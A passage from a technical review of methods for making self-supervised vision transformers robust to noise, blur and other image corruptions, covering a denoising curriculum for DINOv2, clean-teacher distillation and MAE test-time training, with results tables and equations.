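$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINOv2}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big(T_{\text{dn}}(x_{\text{dn}}),\, S(x)\big)$$

The student $S$ receives a view of the noisy image $x$. The frozen teacher receives a view of the denoised image $x_{\text{dn}}$, with the same cropping and alterations as the ordinary teacher's view. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ is DINOv2's usual loss for matching a student to a teacher, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor.

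The frozen teacher has to come from the same training run as the encoder. A teacher from a separate run on the same denoised images raised accuracy by only 1.1 points with a weak anchor, and made the encoder worse than no anchor with a strong one. DINO's output scores have no assigned meaning, so the same score presumably means different things in different runs.

The next table gives linear-probe accuracy for a ViT-Small pretrained on 50,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The training and test images have Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, on a 0–255 brightness scale. At $\sigma = 255$, people can't recognize many of the images. In the last column, a denoiser cleans every training and test image.

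| Noise | Epochs | Noisy images only | Curriculum | Curriculum with anchor | Denoiser kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 50$ | 200 | 65.0% | 72.8% | – | 71.8% |
| $\sigma = 50$ | 1,000 | 76.5% | 78.1% | – | 78.2% |
| $\sigma = 100$ | 200 | 55.4% | 68.1% | – | 69.0% |
| $\sigma = 100$ | 1,000 | 71.6% | 73.6% | – | 74.4% |
| $\sigma = 255$ | 200 | 35.8% | 47.9% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| $\sigma = 255$ | 1,000 | 56.8% | 59.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% |

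The curriculum nearly matches the pipeline that keeps its denoiser, except when training is short and the noise is extreme. But much of its advantage over training on noisy images alone disappears with longer training, shrinking from 12.7 points to 2.0 at $\sigma = 100$. The method seems mainly to speed up training, reaching the same accuracy in roughly half the time by Lu and colleagues' estimate.

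On full ImageNet, a ViT-Base gained only 0.2 points from the curriculum at $\sigma = 100$ and 2.5 points at $\sigma = 255$. With the anchor, the gains were 0.8 or 1.4 points at $\sigma = 100$ and 3.9 or 4.8 points at $\sigma = 255$, depending on which of two tables in the paper is correct.

The curriculum also helped other methods on the 100 classes, though less than it helped DINOv2. At $\sigma = 100$ it added 5.8 points for iBOT, 4.2 for DINO, 3.1 for MoCo v3, 2.1 for SimCLR and 0.9 for SimSiam.

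Clean accuracy was generally no lower than with training on noisy images alone. The ViT-Base pretrained at $\sigma = 100$ scored 74.1% on clean photographs without the curriculum, 74.3% with it and 75.2% with the anchor. An encoder pretrained on clean images scored 79.0%, so the method recovers only a little of the accuracy lost to noise.

Lu and colleagues tested the encoder only on the type and strength of noise used in its pretraining, which the rules of ImageNet-C don't allow. Mixed image quality may also be harder to handle. When clean images replaced a tenth of the noisy ones in both training and testing, the curriculum's accuracy at $\sigma = 50$ fell from 72.8% to 71.6%, even though the test seemed easier.

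### Copying a teacher that sees clean images

If clean images are available, an encoder can learn directly what its features should have been without the damage. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, start with two copies of DINO's ViT-B/16. The teacher stays frozen and receives the clean image. The student receives a distorted copy and learns to reproduce the teacher's features. No labels are involved at this stage. The loss has three parts, all taken from the last layer:

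$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_S^{\text{cls}} - h_T^{\text{cls}} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \lVert h_S^p - h_T^p \rVert^2 + \frac{50}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(a_T^k \,\|\, a_S^k\right)$$

The first term compares the class tokens of the student and teacher, and the second compares their features for each of the $P$ patches. In the third, $a^k$ describes how attention head $k$ distributes the class token's attention over the patches, after some smoothing. This term has a weight of 50 because it is small.

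The frozen teacher gives each image its own target, which helps prevent the collapse in accuracy that Liu and colleagues saw when they trained an encoder only to keep its embeddings from changing.

Alexis and colleagues trained the student for 25 epochs on about 130,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They then fine-tuned it with labels on distorted images and tested it on the same distortion. The baseline was the original DINO encoder, fine-tuned on the same distorted images without the distillation.

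| Distortion | Fine-tuned only | Distilled, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels missing | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 5$ | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 9$ | 80.1% | 83.9% |

The gains range from 1.3 to 3.9 points. Some of this may come from extra training, since the student had 25 epochs on distorted images before fine-tuning began. Matching only the class token provides most of the benefit. Under the stronger noise, it gave 84.1%, and adding the other two parts of the loss raised this to 84.6%.

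An earlier method built on a CLIP ResNet-101 did better when pixels were missing (83.9% with 90% gone) but worse on noise and blur.

Distillation helped much more on some other datasets. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labeled training images, it raised accuracy under the stronger noise from 80.0% to 92.1%. This agrees with a separate test on ImageNet photographs, where the advantage was largest with few labels.

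The method requires knowing the distortion in advance, and Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each one. The student kept its advantage when they made the same distortion stronger than in training, but they didn't test a student trained on noisy images on blurred ones, or the reverse. They also don't report accuracy on clean images, so how much specializing reduces it is unknown.

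A single encoder can probably learn to handle several kinds of corruption. PhiJEPA, for example, became more robust to several at once, though most of them resembled its training augmentations. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a similar sharp-to-blurred scheme in *DINO-Detect* to detect AI-generated pictures, training only small networks on top of a frozen DINOv3.

### Adapting the encoder to each test image

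Test-time training doesn't require knowing the corruption in advance. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) train the encoder on each test image just before classifying it. This needs no label because MAE's task is to predict hidden patches of the image, and the original patches serve as the targets.

They start with MAE's ViT-Large encoder $f_0$ and its decoder $g_0$. With the encoder frozen, they train a classifier $h_0$ on labeled ImageNet photographs. The classifier is itself a ViT-Base, not just a linear layer. When a test image $x$ arrives, a program makes 128 copies of it, hides a different random 75% of the patches in each, and updates the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error:

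$$f_x, g_x = \arg\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pixels}}\big(g(f(\text{mask}(x))),\, x\big)$$

After 20 such steps, the adapted encoder processes the complete image and the unchanged classifier predicts its class, $h_0(f_x(x))$. The program then resets the weights to $f_0$ and $g_0$ for the next image, so the method does not require test images to have the same kind of damage.

The choice of optimizer was important. With AdamW, which MAE uses in pretraining, too many steps lowered accuracy, and there is no way to tell from a single unlabeled image when to stop. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy kept rising even after 20 steps.

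Fine-tuning the encoder with labels before test-time training works poorly. Fine-tuning specializes the encoder for recognition, and test-time training then shifts it back toward reconstruction, so it loses features the classifier relies on.

Gandelsman and colleagues trained the classifier with only crops and mirroring. They left out the stronger augmentations normally used for fine-tuning MAE because many resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C. All 15 corruptions were therefore new to the model. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity.

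| Corruption | Fixed encoder | After test-time training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | 31.6% | 50.7% | 19.1 |
| Glass blur | 18.4% | 36.9% | 18.5 |
| Shot noise | 18.2% | 33.0% | 14.8 |
| Impulse noise | 18.2% | 32.4% | 14.2 |
| Zoom blur | 32.2% | 45.9% | 13.7 |
| Pixelation | 49.7% | 63.0% | 13.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 17.4% | 30.5% | 13.1 |
| Frost | 38.4% | 50.7% | 12.3 |
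| JPEG compression | 51.2% | 63.0% | 11.8 |
| Defocus blur | 24.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 |
| Motion blur | 32.2% | 41.9% | 9.7 |
| Snow | 35.9% | 42.8% | 6.9 |
| Fog | 38.6% | 44.7% | 6.1 |
| Low contrast | 6.4% | 9.8% | 3.4 |
| Brightness | 68.3% | 69.1% | 0.8 |
| Average | 32.1% | 43.3% | 11.2 |

Performance improved on every corruption, but much less on fog and low contrast than on noise. This is consistent with the frequency studies, which found fog and low contrast harder to fix. The method also raised accuracy on unusual images that had not been corrupted, from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A and from 31.3% to 38.9% on artistic renditions.

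Milder corruption leaves less accuracy to recover. In a shorter version with 10 steps, the average gain was 7.6 points at severity 5 but 2.2 at severity 1. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean ImageNet. The nearest substitute is the mildest brightness change, where accuracy rose from 78.5% to 78.9%, so a large loss on clean images seems unlikely.

They also offer a theoretical reason why one image can help. In their linear model, the correct output is $y = w\,u_1^\top x$, where $u_1$ is the direction along which clean images vary most. Corruption rotates every image, $\tilde{x} = Rx$, which moves the useful direction to $Ru_1$, but a fixed model still looks along $u_1$. Test-time training instead uses the main direction of a mixture:

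$$M(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^\top$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the clean images. A corrupted image tends to point along $Ru_1$, since that is now the direction of greatest variation, so giving the image a little weight turns the estimate toward $Ru_1$. With $\alpha = 1$, the model would depend only on that one image and not on its training data. Gandelsman and colleagues prove that some $\alpha$ above zero gives a lower expected error than $\alpha = 0$. However, the proof covers an easier problem than ImageNet-C, because noise and blur lose information and a rotation does not.

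The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each prediction takes 20 steps on 128 masked copies, or 2,560 masked images. Each contains a quarter of the patches, so the encoder processes as many patches as there are in 640 complete images, and every copy also goes through the decoder and a backward pass. Gandelsman and colleagues expect the method to suit video better, because an encoder could keep learning from past frames instead of starting over.

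Ordinary fine-tuning with strong augmentation still gives higher accuracy with a fraction of the compute. After 10 steps of test-time training, accuracy averaged 74%, 68%, 53% and 40% at severities 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the average over all five can't be much above 60%. He and colleagues fine-tuned an MAE encoder of the same size and got an mCE of 41.8, or roughly 67% accuracy. Their augmentations probably account for much of that accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, apparently with only crops and mirroring, and it averaged 34.4% at severity 5. That is 2.4 points better than the frozen encoder and 9 points worse than test-time training. The case for adapting at test time is therefore strongest when nobody can predict which augmentations would resemble the corruption.
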